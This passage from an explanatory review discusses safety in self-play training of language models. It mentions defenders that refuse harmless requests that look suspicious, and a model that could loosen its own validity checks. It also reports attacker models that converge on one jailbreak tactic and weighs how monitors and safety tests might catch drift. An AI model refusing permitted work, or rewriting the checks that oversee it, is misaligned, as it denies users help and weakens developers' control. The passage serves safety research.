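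The experiments also show how a changing solver can keep a proposer's output varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3 per cent of its attacks ended up using the same tactic, even though it was given a different request to rewrite each time. When both roles learned together, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent of attacks. This fits the idea that a proposer repeats whatever earns reward until the solver learns to handle it.

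A defender can become less useful as it becomes safer. The Llama model's score for following instructions fell from 24.7 to 21.4, although the Qwen models' scores stayed the same or rose slightly. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning step, the Llama model answered only 53 per cent of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 94 per cent with the full method. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which uses three roles for safety training instead of two, also describes balancing safety and usefulness as a continuing challenge.

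These results can't be compared directly with the Absolute Zero scores, because most of the models had already gone through safety training. But the results make it unlikely that self-play always reduces safety. People also kept much more control over the content, supplying 26,000 starting requests, choosing the judge and deciding what counted as a good refusal.

### Who should choose the problems?

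Zhao and colleagues see less human control as an advantage. They argue that a model more intelligent than humans might learn little from tasks that people set. They hope self-play could "free reasoning models from the constraints of human-curated data", and they suggest extending it to the web, simulated worlds and the real world.

They also suggest letting the model learn how to turn its proposals into valid problems, a step that currently follows rules written by people. A model that could change those rules might find more useful problems, but it might also loosen the checks that keep bad ones out. *Survive or Collapse* showed how quickly training can fail without a validity gate.

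The opposing worry is that a model that expands its own range of tasks could acquire skills nobody intended or tested. In ordinary training, a developer can inspect the questions beforehand and add safety examples. Shao and colleagues argue that autonomous training makes this harder, because the data doesn't exist until the model writes it. They also cite earlier research on open-ended AI that describes a tension between creativity and control.

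A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *absolute zero alpha zero for llm* questions whether finding many new tasks matters much, citing experiments in which models improved nearly as much from one or two repeated questions as from thousands. If that is generally true, undirected self-play may offer little that a small set of human-written questions could not. The commenter thinks choosing tasks for a particular purpose could matter more. Absolute Zero's results give the commenter's view some support, since the solver kept most of its gain when Zhao and colleagues stopped rewarding the proposer.

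So far, these systems have not expanded their range of tasks much. Absolute Zero's proposer can write only short Python programs that pass a fixed check, and R-Zero's questions became narrower. The worry applies more to agents with tools. For example, a proposer with access to an online shop's customer database could start writing tasks that involve looking up other people's orders, and the solver would become good at them.

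A log of every proposal would make changes like this visible. It should include rejected proposals, because they show what the proposer writes before filtering. Absolute Zero penalises invalid proposals, so proposals that use forbidden packages should become rarer during training, and an increase would be worth investigating. A classifier could also track the subjects of proposals and flag harmful requests, and reading a sample of reasoning traces would show roughly how often text like the "uh-oh moment" appears.

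But monitoring the problems would probably have missed the one decline in safety that researchers have measured in Absolute Zero. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a filter for harmful content would have found nothing to remove. The score that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to find damaging prompts might do better, and they suggest using it as a first, rough filter. Calculating the score requires a trial update for each prompt and a set of harmful requests with examples of harmful answers. Nobody has reported using it on a proposer's problems.

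A simpler safeguard is to test the model itself during training. Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests before each update takes effect, recording every change, and saving earlier versions so that developers can return to a safe one. They also recommend that humans review any attempt to change the system's basic goals or safety rules, which would cover a model that learned to rewrite its own validity checks.

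For Absolute Zero, such tests would take fairly little extra computation. Each training step involves up to about 1,900 outputs, most of them used to measure how hard the new puzzles are. Running HarmBench every ten steps would add only about 2 per cent more outputs. However, with 400 requests, two test results have to differ by about 7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the 7-billion-parameter base model's entire decline of 4.5 points could have gone unnoticed. A random sample of 2,000 requests from SALAD-Bench would detect a fall of about 3 points and add roughly 10 per cent to the number of outputs.
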